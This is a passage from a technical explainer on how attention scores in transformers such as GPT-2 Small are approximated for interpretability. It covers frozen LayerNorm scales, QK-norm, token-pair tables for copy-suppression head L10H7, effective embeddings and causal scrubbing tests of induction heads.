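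| Change to the key | Real score | Frozen scale | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B weakened by a tenth | 5.12 | 4.80 | 5.12 |
| B removed | 5.00 | 3.00 | 6.20 |

The derivative is accurate for the small change, while the frozen scale gets even the direction wrong. Both are wrong for the large change, where the derivative predicts a score above the maximum possible for any key vector with this query, about 5.59.

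The derivative also can't divide the score among the parts of the vector. Lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the score, so the contributions the derivative assigns to the parts add up to zero instead of to the score. But many researchers use "linearising" to mean freezing the scale. Kamath and colleagues pass each feature vector through a linearisation of the normalisation layer before calculating how features interact. Their terms add up to the score, as they do when the scale is frozen.

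The choice matters more when the part in question is larger. Removing a perpendicular part that makes up a tenth of the vector's length changes the scale by only 0.5%. The change is 13% for a part that makes up half the length, and 40% for B in the example. This agrees with the advice in *further comments* that treating the scale as constant is usually acceptable, but deserves more thought when the circuit under study makes up a good fraction of the residual stream's length.

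### What happened when researchers removed the division

A more drastic approximation is to use the same constant scale on every text. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) tried this on GPT-2 Small, using average standard deviations from 16 web texts. When all the scales were replaced at once, the model's loss either stopped being a valid number or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

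He then replaced the scales gradually while fine-tuning the model on about 500 million tokens. The normalisation before the values was more sensitive than the one before the queries and keys, so he handled them separately. The first position in a text and the end-of-text markers had much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so he gave them their own constant and removed this exception near the end.

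The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a copy that received the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Heimersheim took this as evidence that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, but stressed that the model doesn't work at all with constant scales until it is fine-tuned.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that encouraged similar standard deviations at all positions. The table gives the models' losses on web text.

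| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The gap between the two fine-tuned versions didn't close with longer training, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit. It also protects against extreme failures. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three texts out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase. They contained tabs, form feeds and similar characters that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the model gave these characters an extremely low probability of coming next.

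The evidence most relevant to attention scores comes from Baroni and colleagues, who removed LayerNorm in stages. Loss jumped only slightly when they removed the division before the queries and keys. In some runs they could remove it from every layer at once, which they could never do for the values. However, they had already fine-tuned the model without LayerNorm before its MLP layers.

These results show that GPT-2 can be fine-tuned to work without the division, but not that the division is unimportant to the original model's heads, because fine-tuning changed the vectors that the heads read. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the vector at the first position grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, far more than at other positions. A constant scale suited to a length of 500 would make the original model's scores for that position about seven times too large. The fine-tuned model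 avoids this problem because the length stays between about 300 and 500.

Removing LayerNorm also changed attention. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Someone who explains a head in the modified model, where the formula is simpler, still has to check that the head attends to the same positions in the original.

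Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from freezing a scale when estimating a head's effect on the output, rather than its attention scores. They calculated each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 Small by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. They compared this with direct logit attribution, which keeps the original scale even though removing a head changes it, as removing B did in the example. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

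In the model without LayerNorm, the error was exactly 0%. This follows from the algebra, since there is no scale to change. The 49% does not measure the error of a frozen attention score, which involves different normalisation layers and two scales. The softmax would also cancel any part of that error that is the same for every key.

Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the effect of swapping in an activation from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 John-and-Mary prompts and found similar errors with and without LayerNorm. Other non-linear parts of the model must therefore cause much of the error, so treating normalisation more carefully won't by itself make these estimates reliable.

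The original models do use the LayerNorm scale for at least one purpose. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which have large weights but shift all the logits about equally. They work mainly through the final LayerNorm, where a larger scale shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less confident. Replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. In principle, an earlier layer could similarly spread a head's attention more evenly by writing a large vector that the head's $\tilde W_Q$ maps to zero, which would raise $\sigma_i$. A researcher who looked only at $\tilde W_{QK}$ would miss this effect.

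### Normalising the queries and keys again

Many recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, normalise the queries and keys a second time, after multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. This is called QK-norm. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) traces it to work from 2020 and 2023 and says it addresses a problem in which attention scores become so large during training that nearly all the attention goes to one position and the loss diverges. *IMU-1* (2026) explains that the lengths of the queries and keys can otherwise grow without limit, and that normalising them bounds the scores.

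QK-norm changes what has to be approximated. Suppose a model uses RMSNorm both before the projection and for QK-norm, with no query or key biases, and leave rotary embeddings aside. If QK-norm treats each head separately, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; \frac{(\tilde W_Q x_i)^\top G\, (\tilde W_K x_j)}{\lVert \tilde W_Q x_i \rVert \; \lVert \tilde W_K x_j \rVert},$$

where $\tilde W_Q$ and $\tilde W_K$ include the first normalisation's gain but no centring, and $G$ is a diagonal matrix containing the products of the learned query and key gains. The scale of the residual stream has disappeared, because the second normalisation cancels any factor that multiplies the whole query or key. In its place are the lengths of the query and key themselves. If an earlier layer writes something large that the head's weights ignore, the score no longer changes.

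If all the gains are 1, the score is $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, so it lies between −8 and 8 for a head with 64 dimensions. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) points out that the learned gains can keep growing during training, which would widen this range.

The combined matrix $\tilde W_{QK}$ is no longer enough to calculate a score, even with $G$ included. The lengths in the denominator depend on $\tilde W_Q^\top \tilde W_Q$ and $\tilde W_K^\top \tilde W_K$ separately, so two heads with the same $\tilde W_{QK}$ can attend differently. Researchers can still freeze these lengths at their values for a particular text and split the score into parts, but asking what would happen without one of the parts raises the same problem as before.

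Some models calculate one normalisation factor for the queries of all heads in a layer, and another for all the keys. *SwiftQK* (2026) calls this layerwise QK-norm, as opposed to headwise, and reports that several recent series of open models use it. One head's scores then also depend on the lengths of the other heads' queries and keys. A single head's queries can still vary in length between positions, so part of the temperature effect remains.

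Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use the information in key lengths. They trained models with 190 million parameters and swapped key lengths between texts without changing the keys' directions. This raised the loss by 0.188 with standard attention but only by 0.00012 with QK-norm. An approximation that gives all keys the same length would therefore discard information that the standard model uses. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the residual stream's scale, because a key's length also depends on how much $W_K$ stretches or shrinks the normalised vector.

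A model can use this information even when it isn't necessary for good performance. In the same study, models with QK-norm had a lower validation loss than standard ones at 190 million parameters (4.10 against 4.19) and almost the same loss at 7 billion (2.90 against 2.89). The same caution applies to the LayerNorm-removal experiments, because a model trained without a quantity may perform well even though the original relied on it.

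Tao and colleagues propose QK-MAP to control the scores while keeping information about length. It passes the input through sines and cosines with learned frequencies before forming the queries and keys. QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every model size they tested, including 2.86 at 7 billion parameters. If developers adopt it, a score will no longer be bilinear in the residual stream even after a researcher freezes every scale, so splitting the stream into parts will no longer split the score.

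## Replacing queries and keys with fixed vectors for single tokens

Even without the division, the score of a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small depends on two residual stream vectors, each a sum of 132 terms. The most drastic simplification is to pretend that each position contains only a single token, and to give each token in the vocabulary one fixed vector. The head's score then depends only on which two tokens it compares, so researchers can calculate it for every possible pair without running the model on any text.

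### How weights become a table

Suppose a researcher has chosen a query vector $a_s$ for every token $s$ and a key vector $b_t$ for every token $t$. Stacking these vectors as the rows of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, gives the table

$$T = A\,\tilde W_{QK}\,B^\top, \qquad T_{st} = a_s^\top\, \tilde W_{QK}\, b_t .$$

The researcher multiplies each $a_s$ by $\tilde W_Q$ to get a query of 64 numbers and each $b_t$ by $\tilde W_K$ to get a key of the same size, then takes the dot product of every query with every key. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so about 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries of the matrix. Row $s$ contains the scores the head would give to every possible key token if the query contained only $a_s$, and the diagonal contains each token's score with itself. For a head that is supposed to match a token with its own earlier occurrence, the natural summary is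 the rank of each diagonal entry in its row, where rank 1 means that no other token scores higher.

The result depends on the choice of $A$ and $B$. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes several options researchers have used for the OV circuit. Some multiply the head's matrix by the model's embeddings on both sides. Elhage and colleagues suggested using unembedding vectors on the output side if a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and others pass the embeddings through the first MLP layer before multiplying. The choice also matters for the QK circuit, because the table is informative only if its vectors resemble what the head receives.

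*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects every unembedding vector onto the subspace defined by a head's weights and lists the tokens with the longest projections. The list gives an idea of which words a head deals with, but not which query goes with which key.

### The effective embedding

The obvious vector to use for a token is its embedding. For a head in the first layer, this is exact except that it leaves out position. For later heads in GPT-2 Small it works badly, probably because the model uses the same matrix for its embeddings and unembeddings. With no layers in between, the logit for "Obama" after "Barack" and the logit for "Barack" after "Obama" would both be the dot product of the same two rows of that matrix, so they would always be equal. For the two logits to differ, some early layer has to turn the embedding into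 a different vector.

The first MLP layer seems to do this. McDougall and colleagues point out that earlier studies of GPT-2 Small had found its output to be often more important than the embedding wherever a circuit needed to know which token was at a position. They therefore defined the effective embedding of token $t$ as

$$e_t = \mathrm{MLP}_0(E_t).$$

To calculate it, they skip the first attention layer and feed the embedding $E_t$ straight into the first MLP, so the result can't contain information about any other token. They also use the name for a version that adds $E_t$ back in, but in their tests of L10H7, switching versions never changed a median rank by more than one.

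Their evidence for stopping at the first MLP is a deletion test. They calculated GPT-2 Small's average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 OpenWebText documents, then repeated the calculation with the raw embedding subtracted from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers did slightly better without the raw embedding. One possible reason is that, because of the shared matrix, any raw embedding left at the end of the model raises the logit of the current token, which is rarely the next one.

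This test supports looking for a token's identity in the first MLP's output, but it doesn't show that $e_t$ approximates that output accurately. In a normal run, the MLP's input also includes the position vector and the first attention layer's output. The deletion test kept both, but the effective embedding leaves them out.

Measurements on GPT-2 Medium also suggest that the raw embedding fades. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the residual stream into the token's embedding, with a length of about 3.1, and a contextual part that grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The cosine between the two parts is about −0.35, so at a length of 9.7 the contextual part has a component of about −3.4 along the embedding's direction, enough to cancel the embedding. The paper suggests that context overwrites the token's identity. But if the contextual part is everything except the embedding,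 it includes the output of the first MLP, and the token's identity may have been moved to another direction rather than lost.

The first MLP has a similar role in at least one much newer model. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a 36-layer model that answers questions about shapes in an image. The experiment replaced one MLP's output at the word naming the shape with the same MLP's output from a different question. Replacing the first MLP's output made the model answer the other question in 98.3% of cases. Replacing any other MLP's output did so in at most 6.1%. The later layers still processed the replaced vector before any late head read it, so this result shows where the model picks up the word's identity, but not what the late heads receive.

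### The table for L10H7

If L10H7 suppresses words that the model is about to repeat, its query should contain a prediction and its key should contain a token from the text. McDougall and colleagues therefore chose unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys. In the resulting table, 95.72% of diagonal entries, or about 48,100, were the largest in their rows.

The result depends heavily on the choice of key vectors. In McDougall and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, the median rank of the matching token is 1 with effective embeddings as keys, but 166 with raw embeddings. Raw embeddings alone would have given much weaker evidence of copy suppression in the same weights.

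A strong diagonal could also have a trivial explanation. The model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the unembedding vector of "love" and its embedding come from the same row, and the effective embedding might resemble both. A head that gave high scores to any pair of similar vectors could then have a strong diagonal without responding to predictions.

To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues also replaced the queries with effective embeddings. Each token's query and key vectors are then identical, so a head that only matched similar vectors should do at least as well as before, but L10H7 did worse. They found the opposite pattern in L3H0, a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token.

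| Head | Median rank with unembedding vectors as queries | Median rank with raw or effective embeddings as queries |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (copy suppression) | 1 | 64 to 79 |
| L3H0 (duplicate token) | about 1,900 | 2 |

All of these ranks use effective embeddings as keys. For the heads that copy names into the prediction in the John-and-Mary sentences, the best median rank with any combination of vectors was 561. The table therefore separates heads with different functions, and L10H7's weights do connect the prediction of a word to the word itself. But a median rank of 79 is still in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary. L10H7 also tends somewhat to match the token at the query position with itself, and the control doesn't explain why.

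McDougall and colleagues built a similar table for the OV circuit, and it agreed fairly well with what the head does on real text. For 84.70% of tokens in the table, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. In OpenWebText, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The QK table may not carry over equally well, because both OV figures are based on ranks, while an attention weight depends on the sizes of the scores.

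### Testing the keys on real text

To test the key vectors, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions for which L10H7 was most useful. For each one, they picked the two tokens that received the most attention, leaving out the marker at the start of the text. They projected the head's key input onto the token's effective embedding,

$$x_j \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{e_t^\top x_j}{e_t^\top e_t}\; e_t ,$$

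and recalculated the attention. The projection keeps as much of $e_t$ as the residual stream really contained and removes everything else. This is more generous than the table, which gives every key vector the same length.

In this test, attention fell by a median of 0.09 from an average of 0.21, and a quarter of the selected tokens lost at least 0.19. McDougall and colleagues had selected tokens that received a lot of attention, so almost any disturbance would probably have lowered it. Even so, the losses are large, and the researchers concluded that the effective embedding doesn't faithfully capture the head's attention.

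One possible reason is that the effective embedding stops too early. L10H7 reads the residual stream after ten layers, and the MLPs in layers 1 to 9 can keep processing a token even without information from other tokens. McDougall and colleagues therefore tried a second vector, called the context-free residual state. They ran the model up to layer 10 with every attention weight set to zero except those to the current token and the start marker. Projecting the keys onto this vector changed the attention by a median of −0.06.

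The improvement shows that some of the missing information comes from further processing of the token itself. Much of the rest probably comes from other words in the text. In the toy example, "Rose" is part of a person's name because "Mary" comes before it. Neither fixed vector for "Rose" depends on the preceding word, so each would give the same key in "Mary Rose thanked" as in a sentence about gardening.

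Words that the model splits into several tokens make this problem worse. GPT-2 splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when there is no space before it. In one of McDougall and colleagues' examples, L10H7 suppresses "Berkeley" as the next word because "keley" appeared earlier. A fixed vector for "keley" has to be made from that fragment alone. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces how a language model assembles split words and finds that attention in layer 1 passes on information from the first token, mostly through a few heads. The output of the three main heads has an average cosine of only 0.053 with what the paper calls the word's canonical embedding, but it helps to predict whether the model assembles the word successfully. The context-free residual state can't include this information, because it is computed with attention from "keley" to "Ber" blocked.

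### Testing the queries on real text

The query side has a similar problem. For each prediction of the same kind, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens the head attended to most and projected the query vector onto each token's unembedding vector. In many cases, the attention fell a lot. It should have changed little if the head attended to "love" only because the model was predicting "love".

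They then tried the reverse, removing the unembedding direction and keeping the perpendicular part. If L10H7 sometimes attended to a token for a reason unrelated to its prediction, the perpendicular part alone would be enough in those cases, and the unembedding direction would be nearly useless. They rarely found such cases. The two interventions usually did more damage in the same places, so both parts of the query seem to serve the same purpose. Some of this correlation would arise anyway, because either intervention can remove more attention from a token that had more to begin with. The rarity of cases where the perpendicular part was enough is better evidence.

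McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents, but they found out where some of it comes from. In the John-and-Mary sentences, L10H7 attends to "John", the correct answer, more than to "Mary". Because the score is bilinear, the difference between the two scores is

$$\Delta s = x_i^\top\, \tilde W_{QK}\, (x_{\text{John}} - x_{\text{Mary}}),$$

which they could split into contributions from each earlier component. The largest came from the first MLP on the key side and from two heads in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9, on the query side. These two are name movers, which copy "John" into the prediction. This is what copy suppression predicts.

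McDougall and colleagues then split the name movers' output into a part along the unembedding vector of "John" and a part perpendicular to it. For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the score difference. L10H7 therefore uses something in the name movers' output besides the plain prediction of "John".

McDougall and colleagues also ran two causal experiments. When they replaced the name movers' output with its value from a control set of prompts, L10H7 nearly lost its preference for "John", and the average gap in attention between the names was only 0.08. When they added to the query more of L9H9's output along the unembedding vector of "John", L10H7 attended to "John" more. So the unembedding direction affects the head's attention, but a query made only of that direction omits much of what the name movers contribute.

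### Recalculating attention from predictions alone

Copy suppression-preserving ablation, which gave the figure of 76.9%, kept the model's real attention weights. McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which they recalculated those weights:

1. For each token $t$ in the text, keep only the part of the residual stream at the query position that lies along the unembedding vector of $t$.
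2. Use that part as the query when calculating the score for $t$.
3. Put all the scores through the softmax to get a new attention pattern.
4. Leave the OV circuit unchanged and compare the model's predictions with the original ones.

This version recovered only 25% of the head's effect. The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified one did.

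McDougall and colleagues made two changes. First, they projected the residual stream onto the subspace spanned by the unembedding vectors of the token and its related forms, such as plurals, capitalised versions and words with the same root, instead of using only the exact token's unembedding vector. If the text contains "prisons" and the model is about to predict "prison", the original test measures only the prediction of "prisons", which may be very weak. The new version also measures the prediction of "prison".

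The second change was to learn two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, a scale $\alpha_t$ and a bias $\beta_t$, and to replace the score $s_t$ with

$$s_t' = \alpha_t\, s_t + \beta_t .$$

With both changes, the simplified head recovered 61% of the effect on text not used for fitting. The changes were made together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

The 61% is debatable as a measure of explanation, because the fitted version has slightly more parameters than the weights it is supposed to explain. It fits two numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or 100,514 in total, while the head's query and key matrices contain 98,304. Testing on new text guards against overfitting, but it doesn't show that the fitted numbers describe copy suppression.

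A scale is compatible with copy suppression, since the head may react more strongly to the prediction of some words than others. But copy suppression doesn't explain a bias, which raises or lowers the attention on a word whether or not the model is predicting it. If someone found a simple rule behind the fitted numbers, for example that the head responds less to common function words, the rule could replace the numbers and become part of the explanation. Until then, the 61% is closer to an estimate of how well any explanation of this form could do, and the 25% is the score of the explanation as originally stated.

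Most of the failures that remained after the fit still involved capitalised words. In a sample of 6,000 predictions, 57 had a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model. In 39 of these, the real head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than such words occur in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues argue that these are cases of copy suppression that their projection missed, not signs that the head has a completely different function.

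Some evidence supports this. If the head simply attended more to capitalised words, the fitted biases should have accounted for most of that preference. The perpendicular part of the query also rarely acted alone, and 80% of the high-impact examples that McDougall and colleagues sampled were copy suppression. However, many capitalised words are names, and each name is rare, so there may have been too little data to fit its two numbers well. Checking whether the model was predicting the capitalised word, or a related form, in the 39 failures would be a more direct test.

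### How a nearly perfect table can predict attention badly

The 95.72% in the table and the 25% from the recalculated attention are compatible. A rank of 1 means that a token's own key scores higher than every other key when the query contains one prediction and nothing else. The rank doesn't measure how much higher it scores, or how strong that prediction is in a real residual stream.

As in the toy text, halving the scores keeps the ranks but flattens the attention pattern, and the effect can be larger in a longer text. Suppose a text has 20 positions, and the head gives "love" a score of 4 and every other position a score of 0. The attention on "love" is $e^4/(e^4+19)$, or 0.74. If a simplification recovers only half of the score, the attention falls to $e^2/(e^2+19)$, or 0.28.

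Ranks also don't show how close the other scores are. The exact token usually ranks first in the table, but a related form may score nearly as high, and it becomes the best available match when the text contains only that form. Related words can therefore affect where the head looks in real text even when the table shows almost perfect matching of exact tokens.

### Fixed token vectors in other models

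If later layers keep adding context, a vector made from one token alone should become less accurate at each successive layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested this on the 1,000 most frequent tokens in three models. They ran each token alone after a start marker and compared the result at every layer with the token's average residual stream vector across many texts. This is close to the context-free residual state that McDougall and colleagues used.

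As an alternative, they measured how much attention a query of one token type gives on average to keys of another type in each head. They used these fixed averages in place of the real attention and passed the vectors for all the tokens through the model's layers together. The table shows the results averaged over all layers. A relative error of 1 means the prediction is no more accurate than guessing the same overall average for every token.

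| Model | Token alone: cosine | Token alone: relative error | With average attention: cosine | With average attention: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.797 | 0.643 | 0.907 | 0.434 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.686 | 0.809 | 0.830 | 0.593 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.521 | 1.183 | 0.816 | 0.640 |

Of the three models compared, fixed token vectors suit GPT-2 Small best, and that is also the model in which researchers have mainly used them. In Qwen-3-14B, the token-alone vector was on average further from the true vector than a vector that ignored the token's identity. The three models differ in design and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size is the cause. Frequent tokens may also depend more on context than rare ones do. But the test was easy in one respect, because Adler and colleagues predicted only a token's average state, and any single occurrence differs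 from that average.

The better results with average attention suggest that including the typical effect of context in each token's fixed vector could improve the method. One way to do this is to average the token's real residual stream over many occurrences. "Rose" would still have the same key in every sentence, though.

Adler and colleagues also tested how much an account based on pairs of tokens can explain when it doesn't have to come from the weights. For each head, they measured the average attention between each pair of token types when both were present, then rescaled these averages to sum to one in each text. They replaced the output of every head in Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, with averages based on the rescaled attention and each token's typical value vector. They did this for queries of the 1,000 most frequent token types in models with 160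 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement didn't change the loss, even though the loss was falling quickly. It began to make a difference at around step 128, and the gap between the losses with and without it grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. The gap was still growing at the end of training. The early success is weak evidence for token tables, because attention still depended little on token type. A head's attention varied between token types by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, compared with more than 20 by the end.

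At the end of training, the larger models had a lower loss than the smaller ones, but with the replacement their losses were similar. Most of the benefit of size therefore came from processing that depends on context. The experiment replaced the values as well as the attention patterns, and it replaced all the heads at once, so it can't show how much of the increase in loss came from the attention tables. It also doesn't rule out that some individual heads follow token pairs closely.

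An experiment on Qwen3-8B separates the query from the key more cleanly. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave the model short texts that mention a name, such as "Einstein", and then prompt for it. They stopped the words between the name and the answer from attending to the name, but still let the final position attend to everything. This can't affect the residual stream at the name, because no position receives information from later ones. Any vector used in place of the key at "Einstein" is therefore as accurate after the change as before.

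In two of the five kinds of text, the final position's attention to the name nevertheless dropped sharply in the late layers, and the model often answered wrongly. In one case it answered "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel". When He and colleagues restored the final position's attention to its normal values, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again. In the other three kinds of text, attention changed little or not at all. Where attention dropped, the name's key was unchanged, so the query or the competing keys must have changed. Both depend on what earlier attention heads had copied from the name to the words after it. Letting those words attend to the name in layers 5 and 6 alone restored many of the correct answers.

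## Including what earlier attention heads contribute

A fixed vector for each token can't explain where an induction head looks. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat", "The dog sat down" and finally "The cat". From the last "cat", the head should attend to the "sat" after "cat", not the one after "dog". A table of token pairs gives both the same score, because each entry depends only on the tokens "cat" and "sat". The scores can differ only if the key contains the previous token, which an earlier attention head has to write there.

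### Composition through a previous-token head

The formula is simplest in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Ignoring normalisation, and assuming that position vectors stay out of the residual stream, a head in the second layer reads

$$x_j = E_{t_j} + \sum_h \sum_{k \le j} A^h_{jk}\, W^h_{OV}\, E_{t_k}, \qquad W^h_{OV} = W^h_O W^h_V ,$$

where $h$ runs over the first-layer heads. With eight heads in the first layer, each input has nine terms, so a score in the second layer is a sum of 81 products.

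The textbook account of induction keeps one of these products. It says that the query is the current token's embedding, and that the key is the output of a head $p$ that always attends to the previous token. That output is $W^p_{OV} E_{t_{j-1}}$, so the score becomes

$$s_{ij} \approx E_{t_i}^\top\, W_{QK}\, W^p_{OV}\, E_{t_{j-1}} .$$

Researchers call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output helps form the key. The result is still a table of token pairs, but its columns now stand for the token before the key. The table is $E\, W_{QK} W^p_{OV}\, E^\top$, where the rows of $E$ are the embeddings. A strong diagonal means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

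The formula also assumes that the previous-token head gives all its attention to the previous token. If the head gives that token only a share $a$ of its attention, the score is multiplied by $a$. The softmax can turn this into a much larger drop in attention, as it did when the score of "love" was halved.

*Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the mechanism, describes another possible route, called Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and copies the first one's position to the second. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "cat". This route needs position vectors that a head can copy. The guide notes that it can't work when a model adds position vectors only to the inputs of its queries and keys, unless the model computes positions some other way.

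### Testing the textbook account

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts, introduced the resampling test of that name. One of its examples is a two-layer attention-only model that has eight heads per layer and adds positional information only to queries and keys. The researchers used the attention patterns to identify L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads and L0H0 as the main previous-token head.

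They tested the model on OpenWebText, using only predictions made from certain tokens. They chose these tokens by comparing two simple predictors. The first used only how often each token follows another in the whole collection. The second also raised the probability of B after A each time "A B" had already appeared in the text, and lowered it each time something else had followed A. They kept a token A if the second predictor did better on average by at least a small margin. They selected based only on the current token, so the sample still includes cases where repeating the earlier text gives the wrong answer.

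On this sample, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different document while the rest of the model received the real one. The percentages below measure loss recovered, which is the share of this 0.053 gap that an account restores. With this measure, better predictions can cancel out worse ones.

The test works by giving the induction heads separate copies of the first layer for their queries, keys and values:

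1. Pair each real text with one other text, and use the same pair in every experiment to reduce noise.
2. For the query, take the current token's embedding from the real text and the outputs of all first-layer heads from the other text.
3. For the key, take only L0H0's contribution from the previous position from the real text. Everything else comes from the other text, including how strongly L0H0 attends to each position.
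4. For the value, again take only the embedding from the real text.
5. Run the induction heads on these mixed inputs and measure the loss.

If the textbook account were complete, the model would recover the whole gap under any of these restrictions. It recovered 51% with the queries restricted to embeddings, 79% with the keys restricted to the previous-token head, and 90% with the values restricted to embeddings. With all three restrictions, it recovered 35%.

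Some of the researchers who had written about induction heads roughly predicted the low figure when Redwood Research described the experiment to them and asked them to guess the results. The textbook account is mostly about the key, because that is where the composition happens, but the largest loss came from the query, which the account treats as a plain embedding.

### What the first-layer heads add

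Many attention heads give some of their attention to the current token. When a first-layer head does this, it writes a transformed copy of that token's embedding into the residual stream. An induction head can learn to read the transformed copies as well as the original. If head $h$ gives the current token an average attention of $\bar a_h$, the query input becomes approximately

$$\Big(I + \sum_h \bar a_h W^h_{OV}\Big) E_{t_i} .$$

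This is still one fixed vector per token. It plays the same role as the effective embedding in GPT-2 Small, except that attention heads do the early processing instead of an MLP.

To test this idea, the researchers took the first-layer attention patterns from the other text but let the heads read the real current token for queries and values, and the real previous token for keys. A pattern from another text preserves where a head typically looks but removes any effect of the real context. Recovery rose from 51% to 76% for queries, from 79% to 86% for keys and from 90% to 97% for values. All three approximations together recovered 62%. Most of the error in the textbook query therefore came from choosing the wrong fixed vector for a token rather than from using a fixed vector at all.

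The next refinement let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. This helps when a longer match is more reliable than a shorter one. If "The cat sat" and "My cat slept" both appear earlier in a text, a query from "The cat" matches "sat" and "slept" equally well on "cat" alone, but only "sat" also has "The" two places back.

With average attention patterns, the score can still be written as a sum of tables. Let $P_m$ be the matrix that carries the token $m$ places back into the residual stream. It contains the average attention at that distance times $W^h_{OV}$, summed over heads, and $P_0$ also includes the identity matrix for the embedding itself. Then

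$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{m=0}^{2}\sum_{n=0}^{2} E_{t_{i-m}}^\top\, P_m^\top\, W_{QK}\, P_n\, E_{t_{j-n}} .$$

This sum has nine tables. The table with $m=0$ and $n=1$ compares the current token with the one before the key, as in the textbook account. The table with $m=1$ and $n=2$ compares "The" with "The" in the example. Including three tokens raised recovery to 87% for queries and 91% for keys, and the total to 76%. The researchers tried other selections of nearby tokens, and this was the smallest that achieved nearly all the available gain.

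The experiment behind the 76% kept the real LayerNorm and softmax and tested only whether information from these tokens was enough, so the figure doesn't measure how well the nine tables predict attention. Using the tables as a formula would also require approximating the division and showing that the entries are large where tokens match.

### Why an average attention pattern can mislead

Averaging still left a quarter of the gap unexplained, largely because of L0H2, L0H5 and, to a lesser extent, L0H1. These heads often attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, for example, L0H2 spread its attention over that token and all the earlier copies. Because copies occur at different positions in different texts, averaging over many texts makes the head appear to attend mostly to the current position and only slightly to every other position.

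The average understates how much these heads write about the current token. A head might always put nearly all of its attention on copies of "Democratic", while its average pattern gives only 0.3 to the positions of those copies in a particular text. When the researchers ran these three heads and L0H0 normally on the real text, recovery rose to 98% for queries and 97% for keys, and the total reached 91%.

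This account predicts the model well but explains less. It includes whatever those four heads do, without saying what that is. The researchers therefore looked for a simple rule to replace the same-token heads. In the first layer, each value is computed from an embedding without any positional information, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives exactly the same output as attending to the current one. They rewrote each head's output as

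$$\text{output} = \text{output if it attended only to the current token} + \text{remainder}$$

and took the remainder from the other text. Queries still recovered 97%, so the simple rule was almost as good as the real heads. The keys returned to the three-token account, at 91%, and the total was 86%.

The remaining difference was mostly in the keys, where L0H0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer can split a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and L0H0 then skips back from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it also tends to attend further back. At a full stop, it often attends more than usual to the current token.

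The researchers wrote a crude rule that marked a position as unusual if the previous token was "a", "an" or part of a quotation mark, or if the current token was a full stop or "to". For each position, they then took L0H0's attention pattern from the same position in a different text with the same label there. Recovery for keys rose to 94% and the total to 89%. The rule is incomplete because it treats all unusual positions alike, even though the head behaves differently at a full stop than after "a".

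| Treatment of the first layer | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three |
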